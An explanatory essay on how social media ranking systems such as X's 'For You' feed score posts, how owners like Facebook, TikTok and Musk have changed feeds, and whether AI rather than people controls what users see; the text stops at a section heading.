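# Whether AI Controls Social Media Feeds, and What That Would Mean for Human Agency

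## How a social media feed decides what people see

A social media feed is the personal stream of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter) shows each user. On the large platforms, software called a ranking system or recommender system selects most of the items and puts them in order. It uses machine learning, deriving its rules from records of what users did before instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because much of people's news and conversation now passes through these systems, some writers conclude that AI controls social media and that users have become parts of a machine that AI runs.

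In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three feed designs. In the subscription design, people see posts from the accounts they follow. In the network design, they also see what those accounts repost, so a post can travel from person to person. In the algorithmic design, software picks from everything on the platform, and who follows whom matters little. Twitter was close to a pure network until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, while TikTok's main page is close to purely algorithmic. Most platforms mix the designs. Some still offer a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Ranking matters even when a feed holds only followed accounts, because people rarely reach the end. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

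### Why platforms predict engagement

A company that runs a platform may want advertising revenue, contented users who return, and perhaps some civic good. These aims give little guidance to software choosing a post for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure how one choice affects revenue or contentment months later. Platforms therefore use engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. Every post that appears on a screen produces a result within seconds, even if the user just scrolls past. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes engagement as a proxy for the longer-term aims, and predicting it as the core of almost every large feed, even where the prediction takes up a small part of the code.

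Platforms differ in which actions they count. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, called "Meaningful Social Interactions". YouTube predicts how long a person will watch. Before 2012 it predicted clicks, but it switched because misleading or sexualised thumbnails became so common. A system's objective is the quantity engineers build it to increase, and changing the objective can alter what people upload as well as what they see.

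### From millions of posts to one screen

X offers the most detailed public example, because it released code for its default "For You" feed in January, May and August 2026. The platform has far too many posts to examine each one closely, so when a feed is requested, X first collects a few thousand candidates from two main sources. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. According to X (2026), Phoenix uses one neural network to turn the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers (an "embedding") and another to do the same for each post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total indicates a good match, and the best matches become candidates.

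Simple filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. They also remove old posts, though sources differ on the age limit. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August code, gives it as 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough, lists several limits that depend on where a post came from.

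Next, a second Phoenix network estimates how likely the user is to take each of a set of actions on each remaining candidate post. X's May description lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, pressing "not interested" and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predictions, some of which are estimates of duration, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

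This network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence and computes how much each item bears on the others. Here the sequence is the user's past actions and the candidate posts. X prevents the candidates from influencing one another, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. This also lets X store scores for a short time, so a person who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool.

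X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that a programmer chooses to calculate and feed to the model, such as how often the user has replied to this author in the past month. Twitter's 2023 system had hundreds of them, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. The newer model receives the user's history of actions more or less as it stands and learns during training which patterns help predict the next action. X's statement is about the model's inputs, and people still set many numbers by hand in the steps that follow.

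### The score

The model produces dozens of predictions for each post, and the feed needs a single order. X multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

The weights say how much each predicted action counts, and they are entries in a configuration file. (Machine-learning engineers also use "weights" for the internal parameters of a neural network, which are a different thing.) Antipov lists these values, among others, from the August release:

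| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will take the action, and it does not count likes or reports the post has already received. Some readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which X's developers corrected the next day in a note added to the code. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to affect the score noticeably. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the chance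 of a like adds 0.02 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.009.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weights can affect the order of posts. Suppose a system predicts only three actions, and weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and "not interested" at −20. It has to rank a photograph of a garden against a provocative remark about parking.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 5 |
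|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Parking remark | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With the first set of weights, the photograph scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the remark scores 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the remark ranks first. If an engineer changes only the reply weight, from 10 to 5, the photograph scores 0.20 and the remark 0.10, so the photograph ranks first. The order switches at a reply weight of about 6.7. The model's predictions about the user are the same in both cases, and a platform's owners can make such a change without retraining the model.

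### Adjustments, filters and display

X adjusts posts' scores before ranking them. Under the August settings described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. When the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for original posts rises from 5 to 20, which favours friends' posts that the user seems likely to answer. Another step separates similar posts.

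The system then selects 50 posts for an expected 35 places, because a second filter may remove some of them. This filter checks for deleted posts, spam, violence and other restricted material, and can pass a post, place it behind a warning or drop it. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For example, a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much as possible may remove a post from recommendations while the author's followers continue to see it.

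The software may reorder posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. It puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place. The final feed therefore depends on these later steps as well as the model's predictions.

### Learning from the response

The system uses the user's reactions in two ways. New actions join the history that Phoenix uses for later requests, so recommendations can change even while the model stays the same. The recorded actions also serve as training data. Software compares the model's predicted probabilities with what people did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

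According to Antipov, X counts a person's negative reaction to a post in its ranking only if they saw the post in their home feed, and the reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If a group of people open a post from a link in a chat and all report it, their reports should therefore have little effect on its ranking, although they could still count in X's separate moderation systems.

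People who post also learn from the response, and write more of what spreads. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan therefore attributes patterns such as Twitter's negativity to users and the algorithm together. He says researchers lack both the methods and the access to fully separate their effects.

### What X has published

The January 20 release showed the stages of the system and the form of the scoring formula. PPC Land (2026) reported that it left out the numerical weights, the training data, any trained model and the advertising code, which Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to include. The May 15 release added a program that outsiders could run from start to finish, a module for placing advertisements and a small trained model, but it still left out the numerical weights. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale calls the small model a toy and estimates that the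 one in use is about ten times larger or more in every dimension.

X published the weights on August 13, along with the code it uses to train Phoenix. It kept the real training data private and supplied synthetic data for experiments. It also withheld the full model's trained parameters and the systems that use Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X says it withheld these because spammers could use them to evade detection, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

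Published weights go out of date quickly. Mick, who follows the releases with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" changed four times between August and early December, going from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight for a like rose to 0.708. Since the order of posts depends on the weights relative to one another, the "not interested" penalty shrank slightly, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

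Confirming that X's servers run the public code is harder. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model before the August release. Their test is good evidence that the code works, but it reveals little about the live service. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to compare the public code with the code X runs. Even if the two matched exactly, outsiders could not reproduce anyone's feed without the data and the trained model.

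### Predicting the next action and planning for later ones

X's ranker predicts how a user will react to the post at hand. Reinforcement learning is a different method, in which a system learns to choose actions that raise its total reward over time, including the later effects of those actions. A common way to write the total is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward now, r₂ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

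Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one video would hold a person for ten minutes tonight, and the person would stay away tomorrow. Another would hold the same person for six minutes tonight and lead to eight minutes tomorrow. A system that ranks by predicted watch time puts the first video on top. A reinforcement learner with γ = 0.9 ranks the second higher, because it scores the first at 10 and the second at 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2. Its calculation includes each video's effect on the person's later behaviour. The simpler system may also affect later behaviour, but its objective doesn't count that effect.

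X's published formula is of the simpler kind. The code contains an optional "multi-armed bandit", a basic relative of reinforcement learning that tries several options and gradually favours those that do well. It would choose which little-seen posts to test on users, but X has it switched off by default. In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much these will count. Whatever their weight, a prediction of whether someone will finish a post is still about that one post.

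### In what sense this is AI

A ranking system like Phoenix is AI in the ordinary technical sense, because it is a neural network that has learned from data to make predictions. It is less closely related to chatbots than some announcements suggest. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box* quotes a January post in which X's engineers described the new algorithm as "powered by the same transformer architecture" as Grok, and X did adapt code from an early public version of Grok. A shared architecture means a similar arrangement of calculations, but a model's abilities also depend on its training, inputs and outputs. Grok learned from text and responds to text with more text, while Phoenix learned from records of user behaviour and produces probabilities. Nobody can hold a conversation with Phoenix or give it an instruction in English. In the May code, it identifies posts and authors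 by scrambled ID numbers and does not process the words of a post.

Language models are also used for other tasks in the same feeds. X uses them to sort posts by subject and to detect spam. According to Mick, Grok also labels posts that fish for replies. X's code can withhold the points these posts would otherwise get for predicted replies, though the public version is missing a switch that would confirm that it does. Facebook lets people type what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that language models interpret these requests, and that the ranking system combines them with the thousands of signals it already uses to infer a person's interests.

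## The claim that people are parts of a machine run by AI

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology designers Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin call social media humanity's first contact with AI and write that humanity lost. Harris and Raskin now campaign for changes to the industry. All three accept that the AI in feeds is primitive, since it only picks from what people have posted, but they think it was still powerful enough to deepen political division, harm mental health and undermine democracy.

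At a public event in October 2024, transcribed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari described how this happened. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube gave their algorithms the goal of increasing engagement. The algorithms tested material on millions of people and moved outrage to the top of feeds because it worked best. The companies had not asked for outrage, so Harari attributes the decision to spread it to "a non-human intelligence" that had taken over the work of news editors.

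Harris puts more of the blame on business incentives. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019, he argued that advertising ties a platform's profit to the attention it captures, so companies must compete for more and more of it. He compared YouTube's predictive model of each viewer to a voodoo doll and concluded that algorithms "have already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". As evidence, he cited YouTube's statement that recommendations drive 70% of its traffic and the billion hours that people watch each day. Those figures measure how much viewing follows recommendations, but not what viewers came to think.

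The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2023) is more concerned with how people have changed. In *How We Taught Technology to Program Humans*, he suggests that when a chatbot passes for human, this may be a sign of how "robotic and programmable" people have become. He sees social media as preparation for AI, because platforms got people used to living online and collected data about them that AI can now use to influence them. He leaves open whether people, companies, governments or machines will decide what the influence is for.

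The popular claim combines these ideas: AI makes the choices, the choices form people's thoughts, and people respond like programmed parts. None of the three writers goes quite that far about the present. Harris told the senators that changing incentives could fix the problem. In a conversation published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Harari called AIs "agents, not tools" but also said, "Right now, we are still in control."

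### Social machines

Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, of the University of Bristol, develop a more careful version of the claim in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*. They define a social machine as one in which people and technical artefacts interact to perform a task that no single part could achieve. An interface, such as a form, a ballot paper or an app, limits what each person can do and passes the result to the other parts. The term comes from a 1999 book by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and Mark Fischetti, but the definition also covers much older systems, including assembly lines and voting schemes.

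Two more definitions settle whether a social machine counts as a goal-driven agent. A system is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its actions, in a way that depends on its dealings with its environment. If an outside controller chooses the actions, the system is heteronomous. An excavator is heteronomous, for example, while an excavator together with its driver is autonomous. An autonomous system is goal-driven if an observer can model it as choosing actions by their expected utility, and if it does better than random at reaching some outcome. The expected utility of an action is

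EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

This is the same kind of sum as X's score for a post, but it uses the value of each outcome (U) instead of the engineers' weights. The definitions cover only behaviour, so a system can meet them without being conscious or understanding anything.

Cristianini and colleagues apply these definitions to online platforms. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a customer specifies the work and the participants follow instructions, so the system is heteronomous. YouTube's recommender counts as autonomous because no planner decides which videos will trend. Engineers chose its goal, but on this account that doesn't make it less autonomous, just as each eel finds its own way to the Sargasso Sea even though all eels tend to migrate there.

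Cristianini and colleagues locate the intelligence in the whole system, including its users, because the software depends on users' choices to make good recommendations. The popular claim instead treats AI as separate from the people who make up the machine it runs.

### Why the machine's goal can differ from its users' goals

The clearest example is the ESP game, an online game in which software pairs two strangers, shows them the same picture, and gives them points if they type the same word. They can't communicate, so each does best by typing the word most people would use. While the players try to earn points, the system as a whole produces accurate labels for the pictures, and players can contribute without knowing that the labels exist. Cristianini and colleagues cite an estimate that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million pictures in a month.

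Users' goals can also differ from a system's goal wherever an interface makes their ordinary behaviour useful for another purpose. A bidder on eBay wants to pay as little as possible, while the auction finds the person willing to pay most. A YouTube viewer may want an hour's entertainment in half an hour, while the recommender's objective rewards longer viewing. Using the service also reveals the viewer's preferences, which the system can then use to keep that person watching. The goals sometimes agree, as when someone wants a long documentary and gets one, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

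The designers' goals can also differ from the system's, because engagement is only a proxy for what a company wants. A news feed built to maximise clicks will promote articles that attract them, whether or not the articles are true. The company may find it difficult to change the outcome, because it can set rules only for individual interactions and can't directly control what millions of them add up to. Cristianini and colleagues consider this problem unsolved except in a few special cases such as auctions, where economists know how to design rules that lead self-interested bidders to a chosen result.

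### The claim as an argument

The popular claim is easier to assess as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI selects most of what users see.
2. No human directs that selection.
3. What users see largely settles what they believe and do.
4. People in that position are components of a machine and not agents.

Therefore, social media users are components of a machine that AI runs.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, although premise 2 also depends on what "directs" means. Premise 4 is a conceptual claim about what it takes to be an agent, so no measurement of a feed could establish it.

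The premise that AI selects most of what users see is close to true of TikTok's main page but false of a chronological feed. It also applies only to time spent on platforms, which is a limited part of the day. Mariani's *How We Became Captives Of Social Media* cites research that puts average use at around 145 minutes a day in 2024, or about 15% of a sixteen-hour waking day. Adolescents in a 2023 Gallup poll reported just under five hours a day, which is closer to 30%.

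"No human directs that selection" is true in the sense that nobody chooses each post for each person, but people do set what the selection aims at. X's engineers wrote the weights in its formula and have changed some of them repeatedly, and in Harari's own account the companies supplied the goal of engagement. Harari also wants the law to hold companies responsible for what their algorithms promote, which makes most sense if companies can do something about it. The premise is more defensible if it means that people set the aim but cannot foresee or govern what follows from it, perhaps because competition leaves them little choice.

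Harari argues that trust has moved from people to algorithms, and that feeds might therefore come to determine what people believe. He made this argument in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, summarised in Главком's Ukrainian news report *ШІ уже навчився «зламувати» людей*. On this view, people who distrust governments, universities and newspapers still accept whatever their feed shows them. That may be true of some users. But people with strong opinions also seek out posts that agree with them, so researchers need to compare similar people who saw different feeds to find out how much a feed changes beliefs.

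Premise 4 is weaker than it may look, partly because of the Bristol account, in which Cristianini and colleagues describe YouTube's users as both parts of a social machine and autonomous agents pursuing their own interests. A component of a system can therefore also be an agent. Voters, for example, are components of an election, and voting is a standard example of exercising agency. A defender of the premise could reply that a feed, unlike an election, forms the aims that people then pursue. This reply would require a theory of agency on which the origin of a person's aims matters, and evidence that these algorithms change their users, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others claim.

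### Three meanings of "node"

People who say that users have become nodes in a network may mean that users supply training data, that they pass content on, or that they have no aims of their own. These are very different claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

Nearly every user supplies training data. YouTube records which videos a person watched and for how long, which suggestions they ignored, and how much time has passed since their last video. This raises questions about privacy and about who profits, but people who supply data can still get what they want. When someone marks an email as spam, the filter learns from it and the person gets a cleaner inbox.

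A user who reposts something acts as a relay. Relays matter much more in a network feed than on TikTok's main page. The company's design also affects how far posts travel. At the event transcribed by the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin described internal Facebook research disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. He said that removing the share button after a post had passed through two people would have reduced misinformation and hate speech more than the billions of dollars the company spends on moderation do. People could still have copied and pasted the post. Raskin says that Facebook declined because engagement would have fallen a little. If so, users were relaying posts by choice, within limits that the company set.

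Being a component without aims is a much stronger condition. An assembly-line worker who follows exact instructions comes close to it during a shift, because the process doesn't use the worker's own judgement. Some software-managed work is similar. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for a person who serves a machine rather than being assisted by one. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) gives the example of poorly paid work managed by algorithms at companies such as Uber and Amazon. Someone scrolling through a feed has more freedom. The app offers a narrow set of options, but nobody tells the user which video to choose, and the recommender can learn from those choices only because the user has preferences.

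### Four comparisons

The social-machine account becomes easier to judge beside more familiar systems. The table applies its definitions to four of them and to a feed.

| System | Are people among its parts? | Is it autonomous? | Where does its goal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Whoever sets the temperature |
| Ant colony | No | Yes | Evolution |
| Market | Yes | Usually | The traders' combined behaviour, or the designer of an auction |
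| Bureaucracy | Yes | Only if it chooses its own actions | Usually a government or an owner |
| Feed and its users | Yes | Yes | The company's objective, and how users respond to it |

Cristianini and colleagues use a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off according to the temperature, as a simple example of an autonomous agent. Yet the person who sets the thermostat has full control over it, so calling a feed autonomous in this sense does not support the premise that humans do not direct it. Unlike a thermostat, however, a feed may produce results that the company running it neither wanted nor foresaw.

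An ant colony can choose a good site for a new nest without any ant in charge. Ants leave signs in their surroundings that other ants respond to. Cristianini and colleagues see a resemblance to YouTube, where each viewer's choices leave a trace that influences what later viewers see. The resemblance is real, but unlike an ant colony, YouTube has engineers who can change how much each trace counts.

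People were parts of social machines such as markets and bureaucracies long before computers existed, so AI can't be what makes someone a part of one. In a market, participants pursue their own aims, and prices emerge that no trader chose. In a bureaucracy, officials follow rules, communicate through forms, and may never learn what the whole organisation is doing. AI may still affect how closely the machine adapts to each person.

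### The objection that every market becomes an agent

A critic can object that these definitions are too broad. Cristianini and colleagues count cells, plants and automatic doors as autonomous agents. If most markets qualify too, calling a social media platform an agent tells us very little. The objection gets stronger when they adopt the management theorist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. Read literally, this means that a system can never fail or have a side effect. A housing market that crashed would have had the purpose of crashing, and a feed that made its users angry would have had the purpose of angering them.

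The best reply is to accept that markets can be agents in this thin sense, but to be stricter about what counts as a goal. If an outcome is a system's goal, the system should find another way to reach it when circumstances change. If outrage began to bore people, a ranking system trained to predict engagement would, once it had enough new data, show less outrage and more of whatever held their attention. So engagement is the system's goal, and outrage was a means to it. By this test, crashing is not a goal of the housing market, because when lenders become more careful, crashes become rarer and no process in the market acts to bring them back.

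This reply rescues the account, but it weakens the popular claim. Grocery shoppers are part of a market, and hardly anyone thinks they have stopped being agents. If a feed is an agent only in the way a market is, being part of it does not make a person less of an agent. A stronger case would have to rest on how feeds differ from markets. A supermarket usually charges everyone the same price for bread, while a ranking system keeps a history of each user and arranges a different feed for each. One company also sets the objective for the whole platform, while no single trader can set one for an open market.

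### Comparison with *The Matrix*

The title of the essay by Harari and colleagues refers to the pills in *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which people live in a simulated world without knowing it. *Nothing But A Brain* (Earp, 2021) describes that world as a front that stops humans from realising they are batteries for a race of machines. The hero can take a blue pill and go on as before, or a red pill and wake up. Harari and colleagues argue that an AI that had mastered language could surround people with illusions by telling them the right stories, without connecting anyone's brain to a computer. Their warning was about language models, but they also say that the simpler AI in feeds had already created "a curtain of illusions".

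Social media users know more about their situation than people inside the Matrix do. Mariani compares social media to Plato's cave, whose prisoners take shadows on a wall for all of reality, but concedes that the comparison fails on this point. Social media users know that there is a world outside and spend much of their time in it. Many also dislike what they see in their feeds. In a 2024 Harris poll that Mariani cites, around half of Generation Z respondents wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed. People inside the Matrix could not have had such an opinion about it. Awareness gives only partial protection, though, because a person can know that feeds are selective and still be wrong about a particular event.

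Users can also leave a platform, whereas the people in the film don't know that there is anything to leave. Leaving can be hard, though, because friends, customers and local news may all remain on the platform, which gives people a reason to stay even if they dislike it. Those who leave may still feel its effects. Harris points out in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that people who never use social media still live among voters who do.

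The film's machines also need humans for power, but a ranking system has no comparable need for engagement. It increases engagement because a company trained it to, and the company collects the revenue.

### Bots and AI-made posts

In *The Matrix*, machines also create everything that people see. A related claim about feeds is that bots and AI-made posts are now displacing the human-made material that feeds began with. Bots and AI-made posts need to be counted separately, because a bot is an account that software operates, while a person may post an AI-made picture from an ordinary account. In the Center for Humane Technology transcript, Raskin expects AI to produce most cultural content, and Harari calls for a ban on bots that pose as humans, partly because they can make a story look popular. A ranking system that counts bot activity as engagement may then recommend the story to real people.

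Measurements have lagged behind these predictions. In 2025, Mariani reported a surge of AI-made posts on Facebook but found that no credible study had established their share of the site's content. By 2024, researchers had shown that spammers and scammers were using AI-generated images, some of which went viral. This shows that such posts can spread widely, but not what share of all posts they are. Counting Meta's "AI" labels would not give a reliable figure either, because Mariani found that the company applied them inconsistently.

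Anyone reporting a future figure for AI-made content will need to specify whether it counts uploads or views. If AI produced 600 of every 1,000 new posts but those posts received only 50 of every 1,000 views, most of what people saw would still come from humans.

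## Who controls a platform: the model, its owners or competition

Whether any human controls what a feed selects depends on what control means. A person or organisation controls a system if they can set its goals and change its behaviour as they intend. Someone who can change its behaviour but cannot foresee the result has only partial control.

Automation, delegation, influence and causal effect are weaker than control but easy to mistake for it. Automation means that a machine carries out a task without a person performing each step. A washing machine automates laundry, but its owner chooses the programme. Delegation means that someone hands decisions to another party and can take them back, as an investor does with a fund manager. Influence means affecting a decision that someone else makes, as a publisher may do by complaining to Facebook about its ranking. A causal effect requires no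 aim, so a power cut can change what a city sees on its screens without controlling the city's media.

Software picks posts automatically, and its picks can affect people, but neither fact shows who controls the platform. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, an account of a 2019 hearing, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that nobody can explain in human terms what happens inside a powerful AI system. He also argues that AI cannot ultimately set its own goals, so people have to supply them. These views are compatible, because a driver can steer a car without understanding the engine. But the driver also needs the car to turn roughly as far as expected, and feeds do not always respond to their owners that predictably.

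### Layers of decision

Different people make different decisions about a feed. The table shows who usually makes each kind on a large commercial platform.

| Layer | Example of a decision | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single post | Whether one video appears on one person's screen | The ranking software, unless staff intervene |
| Weights | How much a comment counts compared with a like | Engineers and product managers |
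| Objective | Whether to pursue clicks, watch time or conversations between friends | Senior executives |
| Model design | What data the model receives and how it learns from them | Engineers, who now often work with AI agents |
| Launch | Whether a change that did well in tests goes to everyone | Product managers, or the chief executive for large changes |
| Ownership | Who appoints the executives | Shareholders or a founder, though a government can force a transfer, as with TikTok's US business |

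An owner who replaces the executives can change everything else in the table.

Facebook's software has taken over some of the ranking decisions its engineers used to make. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook's 2010 ranking formula, EdgeRank, used no machine learning. Engineers decided how much a photo should count compared with a text post, and wrote a rule for estimating how close two users were. By 2018, a model predicted how each user would respond to each post, and it could learn that one person preferred photos and another preferred events. Engineers still set the weights on likes, comments and reshares. They also kept an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting, which favoured friends and family even if that meant somewhat less short-term engagement.

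### What owners have changed

Facebook's change of objective in 2018 is the best-documented case of a company redirecting its feed. In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less. According to Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN Business, the company planned that December to adopt its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) formula, and launched it early the next year. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason in public. He said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He told product managers to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family.

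*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe the point system the company used to measure its success. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier.

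Facebook got much of what it had planned. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed improvement in the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it produced comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

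The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its managers decided, but weaker evidence that the new ranking made politics angrier. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and the BuzzFeed chief executive who complained to Facebook that the system rewarded divisive posts ran a company that had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Facebook's spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook describes the goal as improving people's experience by favouring posts that start interactions.

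Facebook later reversed parts of the change. In April 2019 one of its data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In spring 2020 the company reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts, and only those, when they were likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed from user to user. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it if it caused a material loss of MSI. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes around the 2020 election. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

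Executives therefore chose the objective, engineers turned it into numbers, and Zuckerberg decided how far the corrections would go. These decisions applied to the whole feed, but staff can also change the ranking of single posts.

TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* summarises a January 2023 Forbes investigation into a TikTok practice known internally as "heating". Staff could choose a video and push it into people's feeds until it reached a certain number of views. Forbes's sources said TikTok used this to win over influencers and brands it wanted as partners. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own or their spouses' accounts. One employee heated a personal contact's account, and a video from it received more than three million views.

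Heated videos made up around 1–2% of daily views, according to an internal TikTok document quoted by Deseret News, but a company spokesperson told Forbes that they made up 0.002% of videos in US feeds. Both figures could be true if the spokesperson was counting videos rather than views. The average heated video would then have had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures may also cover different countries or periods. Even by the document's figure, at least 98% of views went to videos that nobody had heated. The misuse also shows that individual employees may have power over the feed that the company never meant to give them.

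The most direct intervention by an owner came from Elon Musk, a few months after he bought Twitter. On 12 February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post appeared on screens nearly 29 million times and Musk's about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk's deputies threatened to fire the remaining engineers if they did not fix the problem. Roughly 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon, the software let Musk's posts past the usual filters, including the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed, and boosted them by a factor of 1,000. Many users complained, and the factor was lower by the time the report appeared on Tuesday.

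Musk called the article "bogus" and said that six months of data on his likes and views showed no boost above normal levels, according to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023). He did acknowledge a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The two reporters stood by their story. The bug could explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, but not the special multiplier that Platformer's sources described. Some of the work may have been a repair, since some engineers thought Musk's posts had been appearing only about half as often as they should. If the report is accurate, one owner needed no more than a day to change what millions of people saw, overriding the model's predictions of what would interest them.

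### Choices nobody reviews

These interventions are exceptions, and the argument that the model is in control starts with the rest of the feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users and shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. That is roughly 160 billion choices a day. Reviewing each one for a single second would take more than five million people working eight-hour shifts.

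Engineers also struggle to explain the rankings. In the testimony, Wolfram says that the features a machine derives from posts almost never have a meaning humans can understand. An engineer may know exactly which calculations produced a score and still be unable to say in ordinary terms why one video ranked above another.

The effect of an adjustment is also hard to predict, because a post's reach depends on how people pass it on. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users. Making each user 10% less likely to see it hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely reduced its reach tenfold. Each person who misses the post also fails to reshare it, so a slightly larger cut can stop it from spreading beyond the people close to its author. The exact numbers depend on the simulated network, but the simulation shows why a small adjustment can have a much larger effect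 than an engineer expects.

Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their ranking systems. He attributes this partly to how they choose to work. Facebook's engineers try to remain neutral between most kinds of content, and they tend to trust the algorithm over their own judgment about what users want. An engineer who works this way will not prioritize work-related posts during office hours, for example, even though it would be possible. To that extent, people have delegated the choices to the model and could take some of them back.

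#### The sleep reminder experiment

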